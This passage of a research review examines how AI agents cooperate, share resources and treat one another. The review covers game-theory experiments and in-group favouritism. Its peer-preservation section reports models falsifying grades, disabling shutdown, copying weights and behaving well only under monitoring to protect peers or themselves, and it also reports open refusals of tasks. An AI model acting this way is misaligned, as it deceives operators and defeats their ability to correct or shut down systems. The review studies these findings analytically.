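Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of other agents' files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average share of each file written by other agents, weighted by the agent's own share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, for example, scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that shares no files scores zero. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high code-sharing score.

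Human programmers also divide work into separate files to avoid conflicts, so it isn't necessarily a failure when agents do the same. But someone who looked only at the merge rate might think the agents had learned to collaborate, when they had mostly learned to stay out of each other's files. The experiment can't show which approach makes better software, because all the games were poor. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

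Agents have an easier time when their work doesn't depend on each other's. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, a group of coordinating Mythos Preview agents found 266, while independent agents found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents were assigned locations. Within those locations, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from searching longer and more widely.

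### Dealing with the same partner again

Repeated dealings should make cooperation easier, since partners can learn about each other and punish defection. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but kept defecting after its partner defected once. It did worse when two players needed to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and it failed to settle into taking turns. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are mainly a starting point.

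*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 games of four rounds. Two agents buy materials from a common stock for private projects. Each can send up to five messages before both buy at the same time. If their combined orders for a material exceed the stock, neither earns anything that round. The researchers used only games in which each model, given all the information, could find the best joint plan alone.

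Agents did much better when they could talk. In games where their goals conflicted most, two copies of the same model earned 63% of the best possible joint reward after talking and 18% without talking. When their goals were fully compatible, they earned 87% and 57%. Pairs of different models did especially well when goals conflicted. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 80% together, compared with 64% and 68% when each was paired with a copy of itself, possibly because copies are more likely to claim the same materials.

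Yao and colleagues simulated a changing partner by erasing one agent's memory after every round. That agent's model stayed the same, and the other agent remembered everything. Two of the models reached the best joint plan in a larger share of rounds when the partner was stable, by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini pairs and 7.7 points for Qwen pairs. Sonnet pairs did slightly better with the changing partner. Each comparison used about 240 rounds per condition, so chance alone could produce a gap of around 9 points. A stable partner may help some models, but the evidence is weak.

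A shared history can even keep agents from switching to a better plan. In compatible games, Qwen pairs that had missed the best plan repeated the same purchases in 31 of 51 cases with a stable partner, but in only 5 of 24 after a memory reset. Both agents could have earned more by changing these repeated agreements, which an observer might mistake for successful cooperation.

The agents rarely took turns, even though alternating would let both benefit over time when only one can do well in a round. The agent with the higher payoff changed from one round to the next only 16% of the time, and only 2% of games alternated throughout. GPT-4 had trouble with the same simple convention years earlier.

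Agents also abandoned agreements, in 17% of all rounds and 42% of those where they asked for too much, according to an AI judge. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds, so these rates are approximate. Not every case was defection, because some agents seemed to forget a plan they had proposed themselves. Others defected after noticing a more profitable option. Showing both agents all the projects barely reduced broken agreements in the one pair tested, which suggests that hidden information wasn't the main cause.

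Yao and colleagues also take recovery after failed rounds as a sign of learning, since agents earned something in 83% of the rounds that followed one. This is weak evidence, because agents avoided asking for too much in 84% of all rounds. But failures were more common in the difficult games, so some learning is still possible.

### Contracts, mediators and rival groups

A single-round prisoner's dilemma has no later round in which to reward cooperation or punish defection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models defect almost every time in this game. Kundu and colleagues reproduced the result with eight of nine models, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Their prompt told each agent to maximise its own points, which defecting does whatever the partner chooses. The result therefore shows how models follow that instruction, not whether they would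 cooperate under a different one.

*CoopEval* compares ways of changing the situation so that agents gain by cooperating. The most direct is a contract. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes the lone defector give the cooperator 2.50 points, both end up with 2.50. Defecting against a cooperator then earns less than the 3 points for cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns more than the 1 point for defecting too. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other chooses, provided that someone enforces the contract.

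A mediator can achieve this without payments. Each agent may let the mediator choose for it. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that agent, so an agent that refuses to delegate cannot exploit one that does. Reputation and repeated interaction are less binding, because they work only if future partners notice defection and respond to it.

In Kundu and colleagues' comparison, contracts were the most effective of these mechanisms, followed by mediation, reputation and repetition. This order makes sense for agents trying to score points, because a contract removes the incentive to defect, while reputation and repetition require an agent to give up an immediate gain for an uncertain later one.

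Rivalry between groups may also encourage cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests the theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups together explain much of human cooperation. Its agents formed teams and played prisoner's dilemmas in a tournament. Combining interaction within teams with competition between them substantially increased cooperation, including on first moves. Copying a partner's last move can't explain the increase on first moves, because there is no earlier move to copy.

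### When similarity gives a reason to cooperate

Similar agents may have another reason to cooperate, even if they meet only once and nobody can enforce a contract. As calculated earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent can expect more points from cooperating than from defecting if it believes its partner is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to make the same choice. At 80%, for example, it can expect 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

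This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, which treats the partner's choice as fixed. If the partner cooperates with a fixed probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *q* more, however similar the agents are.

Defenders of cooperation point out that exact copies who follow the causal argument get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. A causal theorist can reply that neither agent could have chosen that outcome alone. Some models made a related argument in experiments by Kundu and colleagues. Told that its partner was 100% similar, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that they would make the same choice, and that both would defect because both would see the advantage of defecting.

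#### What the models did

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score from 0% to 100% and asked each model ten times at each level whether to cooperate or defect. The prompt described the score as how similarly the two agents reasoned when facing the same problem. Six models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, defected at 0% and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose.

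These results can't be compared directly with the 5/7 threshold, because the study used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The threshold also depends on what the agent expects from a partner that doesn't decide as it does. Most of the models that did this calculation assumed that such a partner would defect:

| What the agent assumes about its partner | Cooperate above, with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperate above, with 3, 2, 1, 0 |
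|---|---|---|
| Same choice with probability *s*, otherwise the opposite | 71% | 75% |
| Same choice with probability *s*, otherwise defects | 33% | 50% |
| Choice doesn't depend on the agent's own | Never | Never |

Results from other versions of the game fit the second row better, even though the switch between 60% and 80% seems to fit the first. When the researchers increased the benefit of a partner's cooperation by 3 or 7 points, the first row's threshold fell only to 60% or 56% respectively, while the second row's fell to 20% or 11%. In these versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost fully from scores of 10–30%, much closer to the second row's thresholds. With more reasoning, Gemini also switched sharply at about 50% in the original game, as the second row predicts.

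So the models were probably doing something like an evidential calculation, but not the one that gives 5/7. Their reasoning showed little concern for the partners' combined score. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning, so this kind of cooperation might become more common.

#### Why the score isn't the probability

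A similarity score might record how often two agents gave the same answers in the past, which differs from the probability that the partner's choice will change with the agent's own. Two agents that each independently cooperate 90% of the time match 82% of the time, which is above the 71% threshold. But the partner cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, so even an evidential theorist should defect, because defecting earns 4.6 points on average and cooperating earns 2.7.

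Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score was based on a particular test, such as personality questions, moral dilemmas or difficult exam questions, but this made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when a high score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma usually recognised such scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

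Wording affected cooperation when it shouldn't have. When the prompt described the score as a percentage difference instead of a percentage similarity, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt merely mentioned a similarity score and said it was unavailable. Agents that accept a score so readily would also be easy to manipulate through it.

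The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five models and let them play each other. In this game, mutual defection earns each player 1 point and mutual cooperation earns 2. Scores based on how often models gave the same answers to a very hard exam were low, and the average payoff was 1.02. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests, the average payoff rose to about 1.72, or 72% of the possible gain. When models read each other's answers or reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they achieved between 40% and 80% of that gain.

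A high similarity score doesn't protect an agent from exploitation. The models, including GPT-5.4 mini, often judged each other to be very similar, but GPT-5.4 mini defected regardless of the score. A partner that trusted a high score and cooperated would get nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini would get 3 points.

### How long cooperation lasts

When agents share a goal, those that cooperate well at the start usually keep cooperating, at least over a few dozen rounds. Yadav and colleagues ran their free-help task for 10, 20 and 30 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 77%, 79% and 83% of the maximum, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell only from 66% to 61%. GPT-5 mini fell from 66% in the shortest runs to 39% in the longest, though its results varied a lot between runs. These figures cover whole runs, so a strong start could hide some decline near the end. They are also little evidence of how agents behave when they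 work together for weeks.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. With 20 agents instead of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the maximum output fell from 79% to 73%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1's from under half to about a fifth, while o3-mini's hardly changed. Yadav and colleagues report that o3-mini's efficiency fell much more steeply, from 95% to 47%, but they seem to have compared two different measures. The 95% is the share of completable tasks that agents submitted, while the 47% matches their share of the maximum output, which was already 50% with ten agents.

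Similarity also becomes a weaker reason to cooperate as groups grow. If each of two partners independently has a 50% chance of making the same choice as an agent, both will match it only 25% of the time. In a three-player version of the dilemma, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, even when Kundu and colleagues told them that all the players were completely similar.

Changing partners seems to do limited harm to cooperation when the agents can talk and both lose if an agreement fails. Agents told to maximise their own points are less dependable, because their cooperation depends on it being profitable. They would probably stop cooperating if a contract became unenforceable or they no longer believed a similarity score. An experimenter could test this by withdrawing the contract halfway through a series of games and seeing which agents kept cooperating.

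In a group of copies, cooperation may also end all at once, as it did in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma. An argument that persuades one copy to defect is likely to persuade the rest, whereas in a mixed group a few members might have kept cooperating.

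## Do AI systems help and protect one another?

AI agents sometimes help each other without being told to, even when the other agent has nothing to offer in return. Some give up part of their own work so that another agent can finish, and some comfort an agent that says it is struggling. In tests, models deceived their users to protect another AI system from being shut down. This behaviour is consistent with concern for other agents, but nobody has yet established the motive. It also varies greatly with an agent's instructions and its beliefs about the other agent.

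### Giving up resources

Cassel and colleagues tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. In the shared-server scenario, the first agent has just enough time to finish its six jobs of about 18 minutes each. The newcomer has six jobs of about 3 minutes each. Both agents are instructed only to act as the situation calls for.

On average, Grok gave up 34% of its jobs, GPT 23%, Claude 19%, Kimi 18% and Gemini 16%. Giving up more jobs isn't necessarily more considerate. The newcomer's six jobs take about 18 minutes in total, the same as one of the first agent's, so giving up a single job (17%) would free roughly enough time for all of them. In one run, Grok offered to cancel four jobs to give Claude a window of about nine minutes.

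Whether the newcomer asked for resources also affected how much it received. As the newcomer, Grok asked in only 23% of runs, while the other models asked in at least 86%. The first agent gave up 10% of its jobs on average when the newcomer was Grok, and 21–28% when it was any other model.

In two simulated scenarios, the giver lost less relative to what the recipient gained. In one, two agents test software on shared equipment. The first has 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its six batches of tests. The second has none, but could run all twelve of its batches with 12,000 units. Giving that much would leave the first agent with enough for only four of its six batches. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi gave some capacity in 86–98% of sessions, and Claude in 36%.

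In the other scenario, the agents run two purchasing desks for one department. The first desk has $12,382 and needs six items that total $12,245. The second has no money and needs eight items that total $1,987. To buy everything on the second desk's list, the first desk would have to give up one of its own items. Claude bought the whole list in 26% of sessions and GPT in only 3%, although GPT had shared testing capacity in 95% of sessions in the earlier scenario.

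The wording of the instructions is a more likely reason than a large change in GPT's regard for the other agent, since the two situations were so similar. In the testing scenario, the agent was instructed to do what the situation called for. In the purchasing scenario, it was instructed to complete its assigned task and warned that it couldn't spend transferred money on its own list. In one session, GPT refused every turn, saying that a transfer would keep it from completing that list.

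Cassel and colleagues tested the effect of wording by changing Claude's role in the test scenario. Claude nearly always gave when its role was a steward responsible for every agent's results, but almost never when it was an on-call agent responsible for its own service. Much of what looks like generosity or selfishness may therefore reflect how an agent interprets its job.

### A struggling peer

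In another test, two agents had different operators and shared only a forum. One was working on a programming task under a deadline. The other was trying to write a very difficult proof and posted about how badly it was going. The researchers had given this second agent a history of failures that day and asked it to be candid. The first agent's instructions didn't mention the second agent, so it could learn of the second agent's trouble only by reading the forum.

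Kimi comforted or praised the struggling agent in 30% of runs, Gemini in 22%, Claude in 15% and GPT in 5%. Gemini was the most likely to offer practical help, in 29% of runs. Grok did neither, but only because it got stuck posting that it was idle. Exact duplicates made up 88% of its 37,119 messages, so its score is weak evidence about how willing it is to help.

Some of the difference between models comes from how often they wrote to the other agent. Gemini and Kimi did so in more than half of their runs, Claude in 32% and GPT in 23%. When Claude wrote, it offered comfort or praise nearly half the time.

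The table combines the results from the settings in which neither agent has authority over the other.

| Behaviour towards a peer | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own server jobs given up | 19% | 16% | 23% | 34% | 18% |
| Gives testing capacity | 36% | 86% | 95% | 88% | 98% |
| Pays for the other desk's list | 26% | 8% | 3% | 19% | 4% |
| Comforts or praises a struggling peer | 15% | 22% | 5% | 0% | 30% |
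| Offers a struggling peer help | 3% | 29% | 3% | 0% | 12% |
| Average | 20% | 32% | 26% | 28% | 32% |

Cassel and colleagues report a different ranking, with Claude showing apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%. Their average includes four more measures, from settings in which the agent supervises another agent, monitors its conversations or designs experiments on it. Claude leads overall because of the two measures from the experiments. Without them, Gemini would average 38%, Kimi 36%, Grok and Claude 34% each, and GPT 24%.

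Any such average is crude because it gives a kind word the same weight as a cancelled job. Claude's low score among peers also depends heavily on the testing scenario. The researchers think Claude's larger reasoning budget may have made it less generous there. Without that scenario, Claude would rank in the middle of the group.

In the experiments where Claude did better than other models, a user asks the agent to write code for research that might distress an AI subject, such as an experiment that gives it an impossible task and tells it that it has failed. In impossible-task experiments, Claude gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini. In 15% of these experiments, Claude also wrote a message explaining the experiment to the subject afterwards.

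Claude voiced more concern about larger models. Across 66 models, from 0.27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86. Taking a model's capability into account as well as its size did not better predict Claude's concern. Claude may treat size as a sign of how likely a model is to be able to suffer. When a user asked Claude to make a false promise to a model with half a billion parameters, it reasoned that this wasn't a meaningful ethical issue.

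### Peers and subordinates

Agents were more likely to support a subordinate than a peer. In the supervision test, an agent manages a worker that is fixing a software bug while a scripted reviewer repeatedly insults the worker. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted the worker in 43% of episodes on average, but supported a struggling peer in 14%. Kimi's two rates were closer to each other, at 34% for the worker and 30% for the peer.

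Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel responsible for its worker, whereas a peer has no explicit obligation. But a manager has to write to its worker anyway, so adding a kind sentence takes little effort. The worker also had instructions to tell its manager how the treatment affected it, while a peer's posts were easy to overlook. Comforting the worker might also serve the manager's own task, since in 91% of the episodes where managers did so, they also told the worker to ignore the insults. To isolate the effect of responsibility, an experimenter could send every agent the same message and change only whether the sender was its worker or its peer.

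Managers rarely did more than comfort the worker privately. Across all five models, they comforted it in 33% of episodes but filed a formal complaint about the reviewer in only 4.4%. They knew how to file one, because they filed issues of some kind in 22% of episodes, and complaining didn't stop them from finishing the task.

### What the label changes

Claude gave more to agents it believed were Claude. To separate this belief from the recipient's real identity, Cassel and colleagues had Claude deal with either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in the purchasing scenario, with each model presented under either name. The recipient always knew what it really was, so a false name could not directly affect its behaviour. The table gives the share of sessions in which Claude paid for the other desk's list, with 80 sessions in each cell.

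| Actual recipient | Labelled Claude Opus 4.8 | Labelled GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Averaged over both recipients, the Claude label raised giving from 21% to 55%. Changing the actual model made almost no difference, with 37% for real Claude recipients and 39% for real GPT recipients. So the name alone was enough to produce the favour, regardless of how alike the agents really were or how the recipient behaved. The agents had no shared history, so the favour can't have come from a relationship between them. Outside the laboratory, an agent could lie about its name.

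Two labels aren't enough to tell whether Claude was favouring Claude or disfavouring GPT. When all the labels were truthful, Claude gave in 45% of sessions with Claude, 35% with Kimi, 30% with Gemini, 15% with GPT and 5% with Grok. Each figure comes from only 20 sessions, but together they suggest that both may be true. A neutral label, such as an invented model name, would provide a baseline.

Claude's public explanations did not reveal the pattern. It usually said it was maximising efficiency when it gave to an agent labelled as Claude, and focusing on its task when it refused an agent with another label. The researchers later obtained summaries of its reasoning in 40 sessions between two Claude agents. In about ten, Claude indicated that the recipient's identity had influenced its decision. It reasoned, for example, that there was no real competition because copies of itself ran both desks.

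This reasoning is closer to self-interest, with a broader idea of the self, than to concern for another agent. It also resembles the reasoning of models that cooperate when they believe their partner is similar. But in the purchasing scenario, Claude had to give something up, and the recipient couldn't reciprocate.

#### How general the favour is

Claude's preference for its own family appeared in several other settings. Across all seven settings, it showed apparent regard towards Claude models 48% of the time on average, and towards other models 36% of the time. In the testing scenario, it gave to Claude in 75% of sessions and to other models in 26%. The rate towards Claude remained high in a second run, at 68%.

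A similar result from the monitoring test did not replicate in a larger second run. In this test, Claude decided whether to intervene when one agent insulted another. In the first run, it intervened in 85% of cases when the victim had Claude's name and 63% when the victim had another name, even though the conversation text was identical. In the second run, the gap was only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

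The other models showed no consistent preference for partners of the same model. Gemini offered help to a struggling Gemini in 60% of runs and to other struggling models in 21%. Kimi's rates were 30% and 7.5%. But on the shared server, Gemini gave slightly less to another Gemini than to other models. Grok treated another Grok worse than it treated other models, although Grok also asked for less. Of the seven comparisons between same-model and mixed pairs, only the difference in offers of help was statistically significant before correction (*p* = 0.017), and it would not be significant after correction for seven tests (*p* = 0.12).

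Cassel and colleagues also let nine agents from three developers play separate copies of a Pokémon game for about 36 hours while sharing a chat channel. Of the messages that named another agent, 22% went to one from the sender's own developer, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance. This was a single episode, and it measured attention rather than kindness, but it suggests that agents don't always pay more attention to others from their own developer.

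### Cost and distress

If an AI system helps another out of genuine regard, its willingness to help should depend on how much it has to give up and how badly the other needs help. Claude's behaviour changed with both, but neither experiment shows how much Claude would sacrifice for a peer in ordinary work.

In the monitoring test, the researchers told Claude how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened:

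| Conversations left unreviewed | Claude intervenes |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

These figures come from three conversations. In another three, Claude intervened at least 80% of the time, however large the sacrifice. Intervening also sacrificed other conversations that Claude was supposed to review, not Claude's own success. The experiment therefore measures how Claude weighs one agent's treatment against its duty to the other conversations. An agent that didn't care about the victim might make a similar trade-off just to do a good job as a monitor.

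To measure the effect of distress, Cassel and colleagues reduced the struggling-peer scenario to a single choice. Claude had just enough time to finish its own task, so it had to choose between finishing and replying to the other agent. Claude replied in 3 of 450 cases when the other agent expressed moderate distress or less, in 95% of cases when it expressed high distress, and in all 150 cases when it expressed extreme distress.

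Such a sudden jump may not be a response to distress alone. In the moderate message, the agent said the proof wasn't clicking and it was regrouping, which implies it had a plan. In the high-distress message, the agent said it had been stuck for hours and doubted it could finish. Claude may have replied because the second agent seemed to need help, regardless of distress. Testing a message that reports the same failure calmly would separate the effect of need from that of distress.

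The set-up also made the other agent hard to ignore, because Claude had only two options and one was to reply. When Claude could continue its work and read the forum when it chose, it comforted or praised the struggling agent in 15% of runs and offered help in 3%. Agents may often fail to help because they never consider helping.

### Protecting another system from shutdown

An AI agent can also act against the people in charge to protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper Potter and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this peer-preservation. It covers eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Most of their developers have since released newer models.

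The scenarios take place at a fictional AI company. An agent has to grade another model's work or manage the files that contain that model's weights, the numbers that make it up. If the agent does the job faithfully, the other model will be shut down or deleted. The agent has no instructions to prevent this. It learns about its past dealings with the other model from a company document or its own stored memory, which describes the other model as cooperative, neutral or uncooperative, depending on the version of the scenario.

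All eight models sometimes protected a peer through misconduct. They gave it better grades than it deserved, disabled the shutdown process, or copied its weights to another server. Some broke the rules only when they didn't expect to be monitored. The models protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%, but sometimes also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

The highest rates apply to particular models in particular scenarios. Kahn (2026) covered an earlier version of the study with seven models in the news report *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. According to the report, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often copied a peer's weights too, in software that companies use to run agents.

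Claude Haiku 4.5 tended instead to openly refuse tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown. It called them unethical and in some cases argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal can still obstruct human control of AI systems, but people know about it and can give the task to someone else, whereas they may never discover a falsified grade.

Having a peer also affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% otherwise. Kahn reports that one reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for protecting itself was that its peer would otherwise lose a partner.

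### What happened when others repeated the tests

A separate group of researchers repeated the tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, they also found that agents protected cooperative peers more. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

The researchers report 50 runs per condition in their text but 100 in a table. If the original study used 50, chance alone could produce differences of about 17 to 20 points when the true rate is near 50%, so a gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. The original team later reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and also got results that differed from its published ones. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. The replication covered only the kinds of misconduct for which the original had found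 statistically significant results, so it is stronger evidence that agents favour cooperative peers than that any particular rate is accurate.

The replication also compared AI peers with people. In some runs, the agent graded a human colleague who would lose their job if they scored low. Four models showed no significant difference in how much they protected people and AI systems with the same history. This is evidence against a special loyalty between AI systems, at least when agents grade work. The comparison didn't cover copying weights, which has no human equivalent, and a larger sample might reveal a small difference.

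More reasoning did not have a consistent effect on peer protection. Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more when it reasoned more, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected them less. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, it noted the conflict in its reasoning and gave a justification. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more than larger ones, so the behaviour doesn't require great capability.

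The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of its later training. Overall misconduct changed little, from 16% to 15%. Weight copying fell from 9% to 3%, while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 1% to 5%. If this also happens in larger models, a safety test that measures only one kind of misconduct could show an improvement when the misconduct has only changed form.

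### Whether the scenarios invite the behaviour

Critics of shutdown tests argue that the prompts can encourage the behaviour the tests measure. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier tests in which models protected themselves from shutdown. It found that scheming fell almost to zero when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

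Her reply doesn't address every way a scenario could invite the behaviour. The agent receives a record of its relationship with the peer, sometimes with a trust score out of ten, and then finds that one decision will end the peer's existence. A model trained on many stories may infer that the relationship is supposed to matter and act out the expected role.

An agent might also protect a peer with a good record for a reason unrelated to loyalty. It may treat the record as evidence that a failing grade is a mistake, or that the company would lose something valuable. An experimenter could test this by giving the peer an equally good record of working with other agents but no history with this one. If the agent protected it just as often, the peer's reputation would matter more than their relationship.

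Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know why models behave this way. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve others. The abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* makes a stronger claim, describing protecting peers as a goal that models pursue. Agents in the experiments disobeyed instructions in ways that benefited a peer, which would matter in a real company whatever the cause. But the cause affects how often it would happen there. If the agents were playing a role that the scenario suggested, they might behave differently in ordinary work. If they were applying too broad an idea of harm, the problem could arise wherever an agent has to give a bad grade or delete a model.

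### Should AI systems look after one another?

Caviola, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) propose a field of research called inter-AI morality, which would study how AI systems treat one another and how they should. According to Cassel and colleagues, the proposal distinguishes four scales: pairs, small groups, organisations and whole populations. Most experiments on AI systems' regard for one another have so far involved pairs.

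One argument for AI systems treating one another well is that they might have experiences or preferences, which would mean others could harm them. In that case, other AI systems may come to affect them more than people do, because a growing share of their interactions is with other agents. Some researchers expect that AI systems could be conscious in the near future, while others argue that consciousness probably requires a living body. Treating agents well might also make them behave more predictably, whether or not they have experiences.

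The main argument against strong regard is that it could undermine human control. Monitoring, modifying and shutting down AI systems are standard safety measures, but they could also count as harms to those systems. An agent that wants to spare its peers such harms has a reason to obstruct the people who carry out these measures. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents risked their own scores to help others, though Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether regard was the reason.

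These arguments are easier to reconcile if agents show their regard openly. In Cassel and colleagues' experiments, agents sometimes objected, refused or added protections for the subject, but the researchers found no covert sabotage. The agents almost never refused the two research requests that the researchers judged especially valuable for safety. Claude refused or changed 51% of requests to build an experiment intended to distress a model when the user said it wasn't for research, but 15% when the user said it might inform future research.

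Even open refusal could become a problem if people depend on AI systems to train other AI systems. Claude declined every request to train a model to deny or misreport its inner states. Cassel and colleagues considered these requests harmful, but note that a model that refuses training it disagrees with could also refuse training that people need. They don't settle how much freedom to refuse a model should have.

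When one agent is generous to another, it usually gives away something that belongs to someone else. In the purchasing scenario, both desks serve one department, which gets more items overall if the first desk shares. If the agents worked for different companies, the same transfer would spend one company's money on the other's supplies. An operator might welcome its agent encouraging a struggling one, but not missing a deadline to help it.

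Agents that favour some models over others could also harm the people agents represent. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers better terms to customers whose agents run on Claude than to those whose agents run on GPT. Hiding the model's name might prevent some of this, since the name mattered much more than the actual model in the purchasing scenario. But hiding the name wouldn't help if one agent could recognise another from its writing.

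## What does scarcity do to cooperation?

When a shared resource runs short, groups of AI agents often use it up, even when every agent would do better by taking less. In many cases they haven't worked out how much they can safely take, or have no way to agree on who should take less. In a simulation where agents could die, a few models attacked other agents for supplies, but this result comes from very few trials. When agents shared a goal, some gave up their own energy to revive others.

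### The shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five agents, all running on the same model, share a renewable resource. In the best-known version, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, and they all fish at once. They then learn what each agent caught and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The game lasts 12 months, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is treated as dead and the game ends early.

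If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and double back to 100. If each catches 12, the months begin with 100, 80 and 40 tons, and the lake is empty in the third. With a total monthly catch *H* and a stock *S*ₜ, the stock below the limit follows

*S*ₜ₊₁ = 2(*S*ₜ − *H*)

which is the same as

*S*ₜ₊₁ − 2*H* = 2(*S*ₜ − 2*H*)

So a lake can support a monthly catch of *H* only if it holds at least 2*H*, and any shortfall doubles every month. Even a total monthly catch of 51 tons, one more than the lake can replace, empties it in the sixth month.

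Even an agent that doesn't care about the others has a reason to limit its catch. Five agents that each catch 10 tons a month for 12 months end up with 120 tons apiece, while five that empty the lake at once get 20 tons each. But each agent still has an incentive to take more, because it keeps all of the extra catch while all five share the loss.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories polluted, running each model five times per scenario. GPT-4o sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the other models never managed this, and many exhausted the resource in the first month. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

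Poor understanding seems to explain these failures better than greed. When the researchers asked each model on its own how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Groups lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence warning that the stock would fall if everyone took more than a stated limit. The warning was based on an idea from moral philosophy called universalization ("What if everybody does that?"). But it also gave the agents the limit, so it may have helped by sparing them the calculation.

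The researchers also tested how a selfish newcomer affects an established group. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The survival rate fell from 53% (eight of 15 runs) to 33% (five of 15), a difference that could easily be chance. However, the average catch per agent also fell by nearly half, and the catches became less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after discussions with the others.

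### Newer models and a shrinking lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked with fish in every run, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. In mixed groups, DeepSeek agents could persuade GPT-4o-mini to catch less, but only after the first harvest, because the agents couldn't talk before it. Groups of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always saved the lake. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents saved it in one run out of three, and groups with three or more never did.

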